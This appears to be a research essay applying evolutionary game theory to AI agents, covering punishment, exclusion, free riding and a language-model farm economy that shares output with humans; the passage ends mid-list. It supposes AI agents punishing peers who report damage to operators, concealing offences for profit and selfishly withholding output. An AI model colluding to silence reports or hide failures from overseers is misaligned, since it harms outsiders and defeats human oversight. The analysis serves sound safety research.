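Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, studied the simplest agent of this kind, the retaliator. In their computer simulation, two animals take turns, and on each turn an animal makes a harmless move, attacks or retreats. Each attack has a 10 percent chance of seriously injuring the opponent. An animal gains 60 points for winning, loses 100 for a serious injury and, if uninjured, gains up to 20 for the time saved by a short contest. A "mouse", their version of the dove, retreats as soon as the other animal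 attacks. A hawk attacks on every turn. A retaliator starts with a harmless move and attacks only an opponent that has attacked it.

Maynard Smith and Price ran 2,000 contests for every pairing of five strategies. Hawks averaged 80 points against mice but −18.1 against retaliators, while retaliators averaged 29 against each other. A lone hawk therefore can't invade a population of retaliators. A mouse also averages 29 among retaliators, because nobody attacks it. Maynard Smith and Price noted this tie but still called the retaliator an ESS. Strictly, it fails the second part of the test, which requires a retaliator to score more against a mouse than another mouse does, because both average 29. Mice can therefore become more common by chance.

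As mice become more common, "prober-retaliators" benefit before hawks do. A prober-retaliator attacks without provocation 5 percent of the time, continues if the opponent doesn't fight back, and stops if it does. Its average payoff is 26.9 against retaliators and 56.7 against mice, so it does better than retaliators, which average 29, once mice make up $2.1/29.8$, or 7 percent, of the population. By the same arithmetic, hawks need 48 percent mice. An aggressive agent that tests its neighbours and backs off when they resist therefore becomes a threat much sooner than one that always attacks.

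### How many punishers are enough

Suppose that a share $e$ of a restrained population punishes hawks and the rest are plain doves. Each punishment costs the hawk $f$. A rare hawk takes $V$ from everyone it meets and loses $f$ in a share $e$ of encounters, so it earns $V-ef$. The restrained agents earn $V/2$. Hawks therefore invade when

$$e<\frac{V}{2f}.$$

This is the earlier condition on the expected penalty, with the share of agents that punish as the probability of punishment. With $V=4$ and $f=5$, hawks invade when fewer than 40 percent of agents punish. With the same $V$ and $f$ less than 2, they invade even if every agent punishes.

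A retaliator fits the same formula. In the version that Jones (2008), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, sets out in terms of $V$ and $C$, a hawk earns $(V-C)/2$ against a retaliator instead of the $V$ it takes from a dove. Its loss is $f=(V+C)/2$, and hawks invade when

$$e<\frac{V}{V+C}.$$

That is 29 percent for $V=4$ and $C=10$, and 98 percent for software agents that recover quickly from a lost fight, with $C=0.1$. Fighting back hardly deters an opponent that can restart within minutes, so a punisher would have to take away something a restart doesn't restore, such as a credential.

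The outcome also depends on the starting mix. Jones simulated the game from two mixes. Equal thirds of hawks, doves and retaliators ended as two-thirds doves and one-third hawks, with no retaliators. The other mix ended as 69 percent retaliators and 31 percent doves, with no hawks.

### Why punishers disappear

A dove living among punishers is a second-order free rider. It behaves well and benefits from the peace, but leaves punishing, and the losses that come with it, to others. Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe punishment of defectors as a public good, which non-punishing cooperators can exploit.

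Each punishment lowers the punisher's payoff by $k$. When hawks make up a share $x$ of the population, punishers therefore earn $kx$ less per encounter than doves. Without hawks, the payoffs are equal and only chance changes the punishers' share $e$. Chance is equally likely to raise or lower this share by a given amount, so a population that starts with 90 percent punishers has a one in six probability of falling to 40 percent before it reaches 100. From 70 percent, the probability is one half. Even after the share reaches 100 percent, retraining can produce new doves and restart the process.

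When a few hawks are present, this drift becomes a steady decline in punishers. Suppose that retraining keeps hawks at 1 percent of the population and that $k=1$. Doves earn 1.98 per encounter and punishers 1.97. If each type is copied in proportion to its payoff, punishers take about 510 rounds to fall from 90 to 40 percent of the restrained agents, which is more than 40 years at one round a month. If punishers also attack 5 percent of the restrained agents they meet by mistake, they lose about six times as much payoff by punishing and fall to 40 percent in about 80 rounds.

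Once punishers fall below the threshold, hawks spread and every punisher has to punish often. With $V=4$ and $C=10$, the population ends up with 40 percent hawks and no punishers. A new punisher then earns 0.8 per encounter while doves and hawks earn 1.2, so punishers can't spread again from small numbers.

Agents that lose little in fights are an exception. When $C<V$, a retaliator earns $(V-C)/2$ against a hawk, which is more than the zero a dove gets by yielding, so second-order free riders do worse than retaliators whenever hawks are present. Schuster, Sigmund and colleagues (1981), in *Selfregulation of Behaviour in Animal Societies*, analysed Maynard Smith and Price's five strategies with the replicator equation. Where the resource is worth more than the risk of injury, any population that starts with all five strategies ends up as retaliators. Mice (doves) can then drift in until hawks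 or other aggressors invade, after which the population may cycle back to retaliators. With $C=0.1$, hawks can invade once doves exceed 2.4 percent, and retaliators outcompete them only slowly, so restraint would keep returning with periods of fighting in between.

### Punishing those who do not punish

One remedy is to punish the free riders too. Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, analysed "moralistic" strategies, which punish defectors, those who fail to punish defectors, and those who fail to punish non-punishers. In the hawk-dove example, a dove saves $k$ each time it lets a hawk go. If other agents notice each omission with probability $q$ and fine the dove $f'$, letting hawks go is unprofitable when $qf'>k$. With $k=1$ and $f'=5$, they have to notice more than one omission in five.

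This works only while there are some hawks. Without hawks, doves and moralists behave identically, so nobody can spot the doves, and the doves' share can drift upwards as before. A small, steady supply of hawks, or of fake hawks released as a test, would help moralists by exposing the agents that don't punish.

The words "or anything else" in the paper's title refer to a more serious problem, which is that punishment can stabilise bad norms as well as good ones, so a norm's stability among agents is not evidence that it is good. The condition $qf'>k$ does not require the punished act to be harmful. If following a rule lowers an agent's payoff by 0.5 per encounter, an expected fine above 0.5 can stabilise the rule, whether it protects customers' files or hurts everyone. If a group of AI agents punished any member that reported damage to its human operator, silence could be as stable as restraint,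 even if every unreported failure harmed outsiders ten times as much as it benefited the agents.

*Collective action and the detrimental side of punishment* reported simulations of agents playing a version of the prisoner's dilemma on networks. When agents could retaliate against their punishers, or punish those who ignored cheaters, punishment helped cooperation less or not at all, depending on how densely the network connected them. This is compatible with Boyd and Richerson's result, which concerns which behaviour persists once nearly everyone enforces it. The simulated agents had to reach that point while their neighbours were punishing one another for punishing or for failing to punish.

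### Competition between groups and freedom to leave

*Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection on the evolution of altruistic punishment* identifies two other ways punishers might survive, one of which is competition between groups. In *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) pointed out that cooperators give something up at every opportunity, whereas punishers do so only when somebody defects. In the example with 1 percent hawks, punishers lose only half a percent per round relative to doves, while a lone hawk among unprotected doves earns twice what they do. A weak tendency for peaceful groups to replace violent ones could therefore preserve punishers, but not unprotected doves. In their model, punishment and cooperation persisted even in large groups.

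Researchers disagree about how often groups differ enough for this to matter. Laurent Lehmann, Marcus Feldman and others argued from their models that cultural evolution can narrow the conditions under which cooperation evolves. In *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2010) replied that fast adaptation drives groups to different stable outcomes, which gives competition between groups differences to select among. Fleets of AI agents run by different companies might differ in this way, but companies also copy each other's models and methods, which makes their fleets more alike.

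Group competition also rewards agents for being peaceful only towards their own side. Sobkowicz (2003), in *Comments on evolution of cooperation*, added groups of "cooperators" to the hawk-dove game. They share with members of their own group and fight everyone else, including doves. His simulations started with 92 percent doves. In all eight runs in which recognising members was free, both doves and hawks died out, leaving between one and four cooperator groups. If each cooperator pays $l$ per contest to display its membership and a fight costs each side $h_c$, a single group gains on hawks only when

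$$\frac{N_C}{N_H}>\frac{l}{h_c-l},$$

where $N_C$ and $N_H$ are the numbers of cooperators and hawks. With $h_c=4$ and $l=1$, there must be at least one cooperator for every three hawks. Such groups resist hawks well, but from the outside they are as aggressive as hawks, so they wouldn't count as low-impact agents.

The other route is freedom to leave. *Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) models a public goods game in which players can stay out and take a small fixed income. Those who take part can pay into a common pot, which grows and is shared equally among all participants, including those who paid nothing. When nearly everyone defects, the pot is almost empty and players earn more by staying out. Once nearly everyone has stayed out, a small group of contributors or punishers earns more than the fixed income, so one of these types can spread again. In a compulsory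 game, players can't recover from general defection this way.

Without defectors, punishers and contributors earn the same payoff, so contributors can replace punishers only by luck. In a population of 100 that is otherwise all punishers, a single contributor has a one in a hundred chance of taking over. Selection drives most of the other changes, so they happen much faster, and the population spends most of its time dominated by punishers. Punishment is therefore stochastically stable, meaning that the share of time the population spends in this state does not shrink to zero as mutations become rarer.

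That result depends on who can punish. When Rand and Nowak (2011) let defectors and those who stayed out punish as well, punishment no longer increased cooperation (*The evolution of antisocial punishment in optional public goods games*). The original model also doesn't cover agents whose customers require them to share a particular database, because those agents can't withdraw to a safe income when hawks arrive.

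### Making punishment pay for the punisher

Punishers would not need group competition to succeed if they each gained enough from punishing. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015) relaxed three assumptions of earlier models. Its punishers could let some free riders off, which greatly reduces the burden of punishing in large groups. Punished free riders could start cooperating to avoid more punishment, and agents could belong to several overlapping groups.

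The second change matters most for the hawk-dove game. With $V=4$, a hawk that shares after being punished gives the punisher 2 at each later meeting instead of nothing. If punishment always works, an agent that gives up 1 to punish a hawk therefore at least breaks even when it has at least an even chance of meeting that hawk again. But Henrich and Boyd note that punishment can't exceed a modest frequency even when punishers gain more from it than they lose. If enough others are already making hawks share, an agent does better by letting them do the punishing. The benefit also disappears if an operator restarts the punished agent from a stored copy, because the new copy has no memory of the punishment.

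Coordination can help when punishers are rare. Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles published a model of this in 2010, which Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters* describes. According to *Strong reciprocity*, punishers first signal that they are present, and each one punishes only if enough others have signalled, so a lone punisher avoids fights it can't win. Sending the signal must use enough resources that an agent gains nothing by signalling without punishing. A line of text on a shared message board would use too few, since any second-order free rider could post it.

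### What people do

In the 2002 experiment *Altruistic punishment in humans*, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter had 240 students play a public goods game in groups of four. Each student received 20 money units a round and chose how many to contribute. Each unit contributed paid 0.4 units to each of the four members, so it cost the contributor a net 0.6 but earned the group 1.6. The students played six rounds with punishment, in which they could pay one unit to take three from another member, and six without. No two students met more than once, so punishers couldn't benefit if the students they punished later contributed more.

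About 84 percent of participants punished at least once even though they lost money by doing so, and roughly three-quarters of punishments were by above-average contributors against below-average ones. Contributions rose over the rounds with punishment and fell over the rounds without it. The experiment shows that many people will punish at a loss, but not how that disposition evolved. An AI agent would have to get this disposition from training, and selection would then work against it as described above.

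Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a similar game in 16 cities, with groups that stayed together for ten rounds. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 5.7 units out of 20 in Athens to 18 in Boston. A major reason for the difference was antisocial punishment, in which people punish others who contributed at least as much as they did. Contributions were lower where this was common. Revenge is one likely motive, because people who contribute little can guess that high contributors punished them.

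Competition between groups seems to increase only useful punishment. In an experiment by Rebers and Koopmans (*Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, 2012), people punished defectors more when their group was competing with another, but did not punish cooperators more.

Most such experiments give the punished player no immediate chance to retaliate. *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008) added one, and players retaliated against about a quarter of punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that couldn't punish at all. In the hawk-dove example, if a quarter of punishments provoke a response that lowers the punisher's payoff by 5, the average loss from punishing rises from 1 to 2.25. Punishers then fall from 90 to 40 percent of restrained agents in about 230 rounds instead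 of 510.

*Cultural evolution in the laboratory* (Baum and Richerson, 2025) studied whether groups can learn to punish together. Each group of ten undergraduates played ten anonymous rounds, in which they could write to each other and punish defection. The effect of a punishment depended on how many people joined in. The experimenters either read each new group advice written by the previous group or included some of the previous group's players. Over successive groups, people coordinated their punishment of defection. A habit of punishing together could spread in the same way through files that AI agents share, and so could a habit of punishing whoever reports damage.

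### What recent models add

If hawks are rare, a small subsidy can stop punishers from declining. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) models a prisoner's dilemma with defectors, plain cooperators, punishers and cooperators who reward others, in which an outside institution can also reward or fine any of these types. Without defectors, plain cooperators and punishers earn the same, so neither displaces the other. If the institution gives punishers even slightly more than plain cooperators, punishers steadily replace them.

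In the hawk-dove example, the subsidy has to exceed $kx$, which is only 0.01 per encounter when hawks make up 1 percent of the population, but 0.2 when they make up 20 percent. The difficulty is deciding who should receive it, because doves and punishers look the same in a peaceful population. Paying agents for promising to punish attracts doves that promise and then don't, while paying them per punishment encourages them to invent offences.

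Nguyen and colleagues also simulated 10,000 players on a square grid, each playing against four neighbours. A defector earned 2 more by exploiting a cooperator than by cooperating. When punishment took 0.6 from the punisher's payoff and 1 or less from the defector's, cooperation fell almost to zero whichever types of player the institution rewarded. When it took 3 from the defector, cooperation was highest under schemes that rewarded punishers. Rewarding only cooperators who didn't punish didn't help. Fining punishers, as an authority might do to discourage vigilantes, reduced cooperation. The policy that produced the most cooperation didn't always produce the highest total payoff, because peer punishment reduces both players' payoffs and nobody receives what they lose. Peer rewards increased total payoffs more than peer punishment did.

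Who punishes whom matters too. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Punishment in bipartite societies*, first considered a single population in which every cooperator punishes. Groups of $N$ play a public goods game, with contributions of 1 that the game multiplies by $r$. Punishing a defector costs each cooperator $\lambda$ and the defector $\gamma$. Cooperation spreads if the share of cooperators starts above

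$$x^*=\frac{(N-1)\lambda+1-r/N}{(N-1)(\gamma+\lambda)}.$$

With $N=5$, $r=4$, $\lambda=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.8$, the threshold is one-sixth. With $r=2$ and $\gamma=0.3$, it is five-eighths. A second version of the model divides the population into two subsets whose cooperators punish only defectors from the other subset, roughly as agents from two companies might police each other. Cooperation can be stable if punishment is equally strong in both directions, but one-sided punishment undermines it. If company A's agents punish company B's but B's don't punish A's, then A's agents have no reason to cooperate, and in the model they turn to defection. Defectors don't punish, so B's agents soon have no reason to cooperate either. Every cooperator in the model punishes, so it leaves out second-order free riding, which real companies would also face.

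Punishment that declines in peaceful populations can also produce cycles. In Ke and colleagues' model of a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation and punishment rise and fall in turn when targeting is only moderately accurate (0.4 on their scale). At an accuracy of 0.2, everyone defects even though punishment is at its maximum. Peer punishment necessarily declines in this way because peers have nobody to punish in a peaceful population.

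### Whether a low-impact agent can punish

All these models assume that some restrained agents can and will harm an offender. That assumption is doubtful for agents built with an impact penalty. The argument that follows is an inference from the penalties' definitions, not an experimental finding.

Suppose an aggressive agent has just overwritten a restrained agent's file and will probably overwrite other teams' files next. The restrained agent can do nothing or suspend the aggressor's process. With the do-nothing baseline, doing nothing has an impact penalty of zero, however much damage the aggressor goes on to do, while suspending the process may have a large one.

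The size of the penalty depends on how the designer measures impact. A measure that includes the welfare or empowerment of other agents counts the aggressor's loss directly, though it could also count the harm that the next victims avoid. Attainable utility preservation counts any change in the agent's own options, so it penalises the agent even for saving files it would otherwise have lost. Relative reachability might allow the suspension for the same reason it might allow the agent to seize a rival's resource.

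Task reward can outweigh the penalty when an agent defends a resource it needs. But punishing an offence that is already over, or one against somebody else, earns no task reward, so even a small penalty prevents it. Low-impact agents may therefore defend themselves but never punish on behalf of others, which would make them second-order free riders by design. If every agent in a population has such a penalty and also yields in its own contests, $e$ is zero and the first hawk can invade.

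A designer could exempt punishment from the penalty, but the exemption would need a reliable definition of an offender. Unauthorised changes like those in the office-task tests are so common that agents treating each one as an attack would punish constantly, often in response to accidents. An aggressive agent could also exploit the exemption by provoking a rival and then "punishing" the response.

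Some sanctions need little or no exemption from the impact penalty. Maynard Smith and Price wrote that purely symbolic contests are unstable unless physical aggression or "other sanctions" back them up, so the sanction needn't be violent. Refusing to trade with an offender counts as doing nothing under the usual baseline, so it incurs no penalty. Reporting the offender to a human operator changes little immediately, although a measure that looks far enough ahead would count the offender's eventual shutdown. A report may also reduce the reporting agent's payoff very little while leading to a heavy human penalty for the offender. If a report reduces the offender's payoff by 20 on average, hawks can't invade once 10 percent of restrained agents report them, compared with 40 percent when a punishment reduces it by 5. A third possibility is to assign enforcement to a few agents, so that the reward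 for doing it can outweigh the impact penalty and somebody else bears the burden.

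## Exclusion: refusing to deal with high-impact agents

Even an agent with an impact penalty can refuse to deal with an aggressive one. Unlike a fine, which takes something the offender already has, a refusal withholds what the offender would have gained from the deal. Exclusion therefore works only on agents that need something from those who refuse them. The agent that refuses also gives up its own gains from the deal.

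### What a refusal withholds

Suppose that two agents can fill a customer's order worth $V$ only if both agree to work on it, and that they then play the hawk-dove game over the payment. A share $e$ of the restrained agents refuses to work with hawks. A rare hawk earns nothing from these agents and $V$ from the others, while restrained agents earn $V/2$ from each other. Hawks therefore invade when $(1-e)V>V/2$, or

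$$e<\frac12.$$

If punishment lowers a hawk's payoff by 5, 40 percent of agents must punish when $V=4$ and 80 percent when $V=8$. When $V=12$, even punishment by every agent isn't enough. Refusal by just over half the agents is enough at any $V$, because a refused hawk loses all of $V$. Refusal also works on software agents that recover quickly from lost fights, since restarting doesn't bring back the deal.

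In this example, a dove earns nothing from a hawk whether it refuses or yields. Excluders therefore earn as much as other doves even when hawks are present, and their share changes only by chance. But agents can often gain something by dealing with an aggressive agent. If a dove could make 0.5 by working with a hawk, each refusal would lower the excluder's payoff by 0.5, and second-order free riders would displace excluders just as they displace punishers.

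Exclusion doesn't stop an agent that can act without others' consent, such as one that overwrites other agents' files on a shared machine, until somebody withdraws its access. It also fails against an agent that earns enough alone. A hawk that earns more than $V/2$ per round without partners invades even if everyone refuses to deal with it.

In *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism*, Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1989) asked why a group would carry out a threat to expel someone when expulsion also hurts the remaining members. They imagine a tribe that hunts together, in which each extra hunter increases everyone's share of meat. A man who skipped the hunt argues that the others should forgive him because they will eat better tomorrow with his help, but they expel him anyway.

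Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's explanation is a strategy called Banishment. A player who follows it cooperates and votes to expel, for one round, anyone who shirked, voted to expel an innocent player, or failed to vote against a shirker. The player also votes to expel anyone who overlooked that failure, and so on. One vote is enough to expel a player. If expulsion hurts a player more than shirking helps, and players care enough about the future, everyone cooperates until the last round. A known last round usually makes cooperation unravel backwards, but here it helps. Nobody cooperates in the last round, so the group loses nothing by expelling a member. This makes the threat of expulsion credible in the round before, and by the same reasoning in earlier rounds. But Hirshleifer and Rasmusen also show that ostracism can enforce rules that leave everyone worse off.

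### When shunning benefits the shunner

Expulsion can benefit those who remain if it leaves fewer people to share a fixed amount. Sasaki and Uchida (2012), in *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion*, compared exclusion with punishment in a public goods game. Suppose groups have five members, a contribution is 1, and the game triples the pot. A lone punisher among four defectors contributes 1, gets back 0.6, and also pays to punish. A lone excluder who excludes all four defectors collects the full 3, a gain of 2 minus the cost of four exclusions. The excluder does better than the defectors if each exclusion costs less than 0.5. Excluders can therefore spread in a population of defectors, while punishers can't.

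Excluders also hold out better than punishers against contributors who don't exclude anybody. When a few defectors are around, such contributors sometimes end up in a group with no excluder and lose part of the pot. If each exclusion reduces the excluder's payoff by 0.1, excluders spread relative to these contributors whenever excluders make up less than 45 percent of the population, and 4.5 percent is enough to keep defectors out. A small supply of defectors therefore keeps excluders common, while it gradually makes punishers rarer.

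These results assume that noticing defectors reduces excluders' payoffs little or not at all. Sasaki and Uchida point out that if monitoring does reduce those payoffs, plain contributors do better and the stability disappears. An AI agent that checks every partner's record uses computing time even when all the records are clean. Exclusion itself can also reduce payoffs. In *Alliance formation with exclusion in the spatial public goods game* (2017), where players interact with neighbours on a grid, defectors die out only if the additional payoff lost by excluding them is below a threshold.

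Shunning can also save the shunner the trouble of helping. Panchanathan and Boyd (2004), in *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem*, modelled groups whose members first decide whether to contribute to a joint project and then repeatedly have the chance to help whichever member is in need. "Shunners" contribute, and they help only members in good standing. Anyone who didn't contribute is in bad standing for life. Rare defectors can't invade a population of Shunners if

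$$\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{1-\epsilon}{1-w}\,(b-c)(1-w\epsilon)>K,$$

where $n$ is the group size, $K$ the net cost of contributing, $b$ the benefit of being helped, $c$ the cost of helping, $w$ the probability of another round and $\epsilon$ the probability that a member fails to help by mistake. With $n=100$, $b=2$, $c=1$, $w=0.95$ and $\epsilon=0.05$, the left side is about 18. A member will then contribute up to 18 to keep access to the group's help.

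Mistakes make Shunners more stable. A member who fails to help by accident is temporarily in bad standing, and a Shunner saves $c$ by not helping that member, while an indiscriminate cooperator loses $c$ by helping. But the model assumes that everyone knows everyone's record. The project's benefit to the group doesn't appear in the stability condition, so shunning can also sustain a harmful project. Shunners also can't spread when they are rare among people who already help each other regardless of who contributed to the project. They refuse to help the majority, the majority then refuses to help them, and they lose more than they inflict.

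### Who knows, and who can leave

Exclusion depends on information reaching potential partners in time. *Early exclusion leads to cyclical cooperation in repeated group interactions* (2022) modelled excluders who must watch a group for some rounds before they can exclude anyone. Free riders keep what they earned in those rounds, and excluding them too late does not increase cooperation.

Admission rules also matter. In the simulations in *The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nakamaru and Yokoyama, 2014), cooperation lasted when every existing member had to approve each candidate, but not when anyone could join a group.

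Victims may also prefer to keep quiet. *Ostracism and Forgiveness* (Ali and Miller, 2016) gives an example with three people who work in pairs at random times. Working at effort $a$ lowers the worker's payoff by $a^2$ and raises the partner's by $a+a^2$. Nobody outside a pair sees what happens in it. If the frequency of meetings and the discount rate are both 1, each pair can sustain an effort of 1 without help from the third person. If everyone had to reveal everything, someone who cheated would lose both partners, so the group could sustain an effort of 2.

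Now suppose people may hide what they know and the group ostracises cheats permanently. Ann cheats Bob. If Bob tells Carol, he has only one partner left, and working with her at effort 1 is worth 2 to him in total. If he says nothing, Carol works at the higher level that the threat of ostracism was meant to support. That level could be at most 1.25, where cheating her would earn Bob $1.25+1.25^2=2.81$, so he stays quiet and cheats her. Ali and Miller prove that permanent ostracism never does better than leaving each pair to police itself. Temporary ostracism can do better, because Bob then expects to work with Ann again and has more to lose.

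An AI agent might make Bob's calculation if it pursues its operator's profit rather than following a fixed rule to report offenders. A lifetime ban on a whole lineage would then give it the strongest reason to conceal an offence.

Agents can also leave a bad partner without telling anyone. Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, simulated a repeated prisoner's dilemma with and without this option, and gave players no information about a new partner's past. The option helps cheats, who can defect once and leave. No population that cooperates from the first meeting is stable, so stable ones begin each partnership with one or more rounds of defection. Even so, the option to leave raised average cooperation by 42 percent across the settings they tried, because players who stay end up with others who stay, and so cooperators mostly play with other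 cooperators.

As with peer punishment, this arrangement slowly weakens in peaceful periods, because players who can no longer leave or retaliate may become common by chance.

### A farming economy without human control

In most of these models, restraint benefits the other players, but low-impact agents often hold back for the sake of people who give the agents nothing in return. Chassang studies this harder case in an economy where AI agents make all the decisions and no human polices them. Ely and Szentes's model includes human buyers, whose prices could penalise a machine.

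The agents run farms, half of which grow barley and half hops. Each round has three stages:

1. Each farm chooses which seeds to plant.
2. Chance pairs each barley farm with a hops farm. If both approve the trade, each gets beer in proportion to its crop. If either refuses, neither gets any.
3. Each farm decides what share $s$ of its beer to send to humans. It invests the rest in expansion.

Some farms then die, and the survivors take over the vacant places with probabilities proportional to their investment. Each new farm inherits its constitution, the written principles that guide its decisions, from the farm that won the place. Farms can read a partner's constitution before deciding whether to trade.

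Sharing with humans is the restraint that puts a farm at a disadvantage. If everyone trades with everyone, a farm that shares half its beer wins new farms at half the rate of a selfish one. Sharing doesn't help other farms either, so a population of sharers grows no faster than a population of selfish farms. Competition between groups could preserve punishers in the model by Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, but it therefore doesn't favor sharers here. Selfish farms are vulnerable only because they need trading partners.

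### Why chains of enforcement unravel from the top

A farm's obvious defence is to refuse to trade with farms that don't share. It could add a rule to refuse any farm that trades with non-sharers, another to refuse any farm that lacks that rule, and so on. According to Chassang's Proposition 1, no finite chain of such rules keeps sharing stable.

The proof starts with the highest rule that any farm in the population follows. No farm checks whether its partners follow this rule, because such a check would itself be a higher rule. A mutant that drops the rule therefore loses no partners, and it may gain some because it refuses fewer. It is at least as fit as the type it came from, whatever the mix of farms. Once the mutant appears, its numbers never fall relative to that type's, so the population doesn't return to its original state and isn't stable.

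Once the top rule is gone, nobody checks the rule below it, so that rule disappears too, and so on down to the duty to share. If $s=0.5$, a mutant that drops this duty when nobody checks it doubles its investment. The all-selfish population, by contrast, is stable, because a rare mutant that shares grows more slowly than its neighbours, and one that enforces refuses nearly every partner it meets.

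The proposition doesn't establish how fast the chain unravels. While every farm obeys, a mutant that drops the top rule gains nothing by it. The mutant therefore spreads only by chance, as doves do among punishers, so a long chain could last for some time.

### A rule that includes itself

Chassang's alternative is a recursive rule. A "norm enforcer" shares with humans and refuses to trade with any farm that doesn't have all the same rules, including this refusal to trade. No rule goes unchecked, because dropping any part of the constitution means losing trade with enforcers. Banishment has the same recursive structure.

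Proposition 2 states that this norm resists rare invaders. Let a small share $u$ of the farms be mutants. Norm enforcers trade only with each other, so they complete a trade with probability $1-u$ and invest a share $1-s$ of the beer. Mutants can trade only with other mutants, so they earn at most $u$. The mutants lose ground as long as

$$u<\frac{1-s}{2-s}.$$

When half of output goes to humans, this barrier is one third. If 20 percent of farms are selfish, a selfish farm invests 0.2 on average and a norm enforcer invests $0.5\times0.8=0.4$, so the selfish farms decline. If 40 percent are selfish, a selfish farm invests 0.4 and an enforcer only 0.3, so the selfish farms take over.

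Farms that share more of their output are easier to displace. The barrier falls from 44 percent when they share a fifth of their output to 17 percent when they share four-fifths. It is below 50 percent whenever they share anything.

### Why the recursive rule fails in a finite population

A strategy passes the ESS test if a few mutants, introduced once, die out. In a real population mutants keep appearing, and several in a row may succeed by luck. Stochastic stability, which punishment achieved in the public goods game with an option to stay out, accounts for this. The modeller fixes the population size and a small mutation rate, calculates the long-run share of time the population spends in each state, and only then lets the mutation rate approach zero. The states that keep a positive share are stochastically stable.

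Rare mutations make this calculation manageable because each mutant's descendants nearly always take over or die out before the next mutant appears, so only uniform populations matter. *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) gives the example of two populations of 20 members, each with four strategies. Together they have about three million possible states, but both populations are uniform in only 16 of them.

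Chassang applies this method to $N$ farms, each either selfish or a norm enforcer, with one farm replaced at a time. When $k$ farms are selfish, the probability that their number falls, divided by the probability that it rises, is

$$(1-s)\,\frac{N-k}{k}.$$

With $N=10$ and $s=0.5$, a single selfish farm is 4.5 times as likely to disappear as to be joined by a second. The ratio of the chance of losing a farm to the chance of gaining one falls to 2 with two selfish farms, about 1.2 with three, and 0.75 with four. Selfish farms therefore tend to spread once there are four, but getting there from one takes three gains against the odds. A lone norm enforcer among nine selfish farms is 18 times as likely to disappear as to be joined by a second, and norm enforcers remain at a disadvantage until there are seven.

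Multiplying these ratios along the way gives the probability that a single mutant's descendants take over the whole population. For one selfish farm among enforcers, and one enforcer among selfish farms, the results are

$$\varphi_{S|E}=\frac{1}{(2-s)^{N-1}},\qquad \varphi_{E|S}=\left(\frac{1-s}{2-s}\right)^{N-1}.$$

In the example, a selfish mutant takes over with probability $1/1.5^9$, or about 1 in 38. An enforcer does so with probability $1/3^9$, or 1 in 19,683. If mutations in both directions are equally common, the long-run share of enforcers is

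$$\frac{\varphi_{E|S}}{\varphi_{E|S}+\varphi_{S|E}}=\frac{(1-s)^{N-1}}{1+(1-s)^{N-1}}=\frac{1}{513}.$$

The ten farms therefore spend about 0.2 percent of the time as norm enforcers and the rest as selfish farms (Proposition 3). The enforcers' share shrinks towards zero as the population grows, even though the norm resists any small invasion. When norm enforcers are rare, they mainly exclude themselves, as Panchanathan and Boyd's Shunners do.

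The formula gives the eventual share of time but not how long the norm lasts. In a population of 100, a selfish mutant takes over with probability $1/1.5^{99}$, roughly four in a billion billion. If mutations were rare and independent, a large population of norm enforcers would last far longer than any period of practical interest. Proposition 3 is a serious concern for small populations, or for larger ones where many farms can change at once.

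### Enforcement that relaxes when enforcers are few

Chassang's remedy makes both sharing and exclusion depend on how common the enforcers are. A "pragmatic norm enforcer" trades with everyone while its type's share $p$ of the population is below a threshold $p_E$. Above that threshold, it trades only with its own type. It shares nothing until $p$ reaches a higher threshold $\underline p$, then shares more as $p$ rises, up to the full amount $\bar s$.

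Proposition 4 states that if

$$\underline p\ge p_E\ge\tfrac12\quad\text{and}\quad \underline p\ge\frac{1}{2-\bar s},$$

a two-type population with very rare mutations spends at least half its time entirely pragmatic. The proof compares what each type invests at every value of $p$. Below $p_E$, the pragmatic farms behave exactly like selfish ones, so both invest 1. Between the thresholds, pragmatic farms invest $p$ and selfish farms $1-p$, which is no more because $p$ is at least one half. Above $\underline p$, pragmatic farms invest at least $(1-\bar s)p$, and the condition on $\underline p$ ensures that this is at least $1-p$. Pragmatic farms therefore never have a disadvantage, and one of them is at least as likely to take over a selfish population as the reverse.

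With $\bar s=0.5$, sharing must not begin until two-thirds of the farms are pragmatic. Chassang's numerical check uses more cautious thresholds, with exclusion beginning at 50 percent, sharing at 85 percent and full sharing at 95 percent. With these values and ten farms, the same step-by-step calculation gives an all-pragmatic population 99 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent for unconditional norm enforcers.

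The drawback of this resilience is that humans get nothing until pragmatic farms make up at least 85 percent of the population. Below 50 percent, a regulator could not tell pragmatic farms from selfish ones by their behavior. Between 50 and 85 percent, pragmatic farms stand out by refusing to trade with selfish farms, but the regulator would still have to trust that they will share later. The guarantee also covers only two types of farm. When Chassang's numerical check added farms that share without enforcing, in a population of 30, pragmatic enforcement still held up much better than the unconditional kinds, which made up almost none of the population in the long run when mutations were rare.

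### A simulation with language-model farms

To test these ideas, Chassang ran the economy with real language-model agents. Each simulation had 100 farms and lasted 100 rounds, and OpenAI's gpt-6-luna made every decision. All farms in a run began with the same constitution. There were ten runs for each of four constitutions:

- **Altruists** return at least 50 percent of their beer to humans and avoid rotten seeds.
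- **Altruistic enforcers** also reject partners who don't commit to returning at least 40 percent.
- **Norm enforcers** also reject partners who aren't selective about their own partners, "including a rule like this one".
- **Pragmatic norm enforcers** return 50 percent if their partner commits to sharing and 30 percent otherwise. They learn the average share that humans received in the last round. If it is below 40 percent, they drop their other trading restrictions and require only that a partner returns something.

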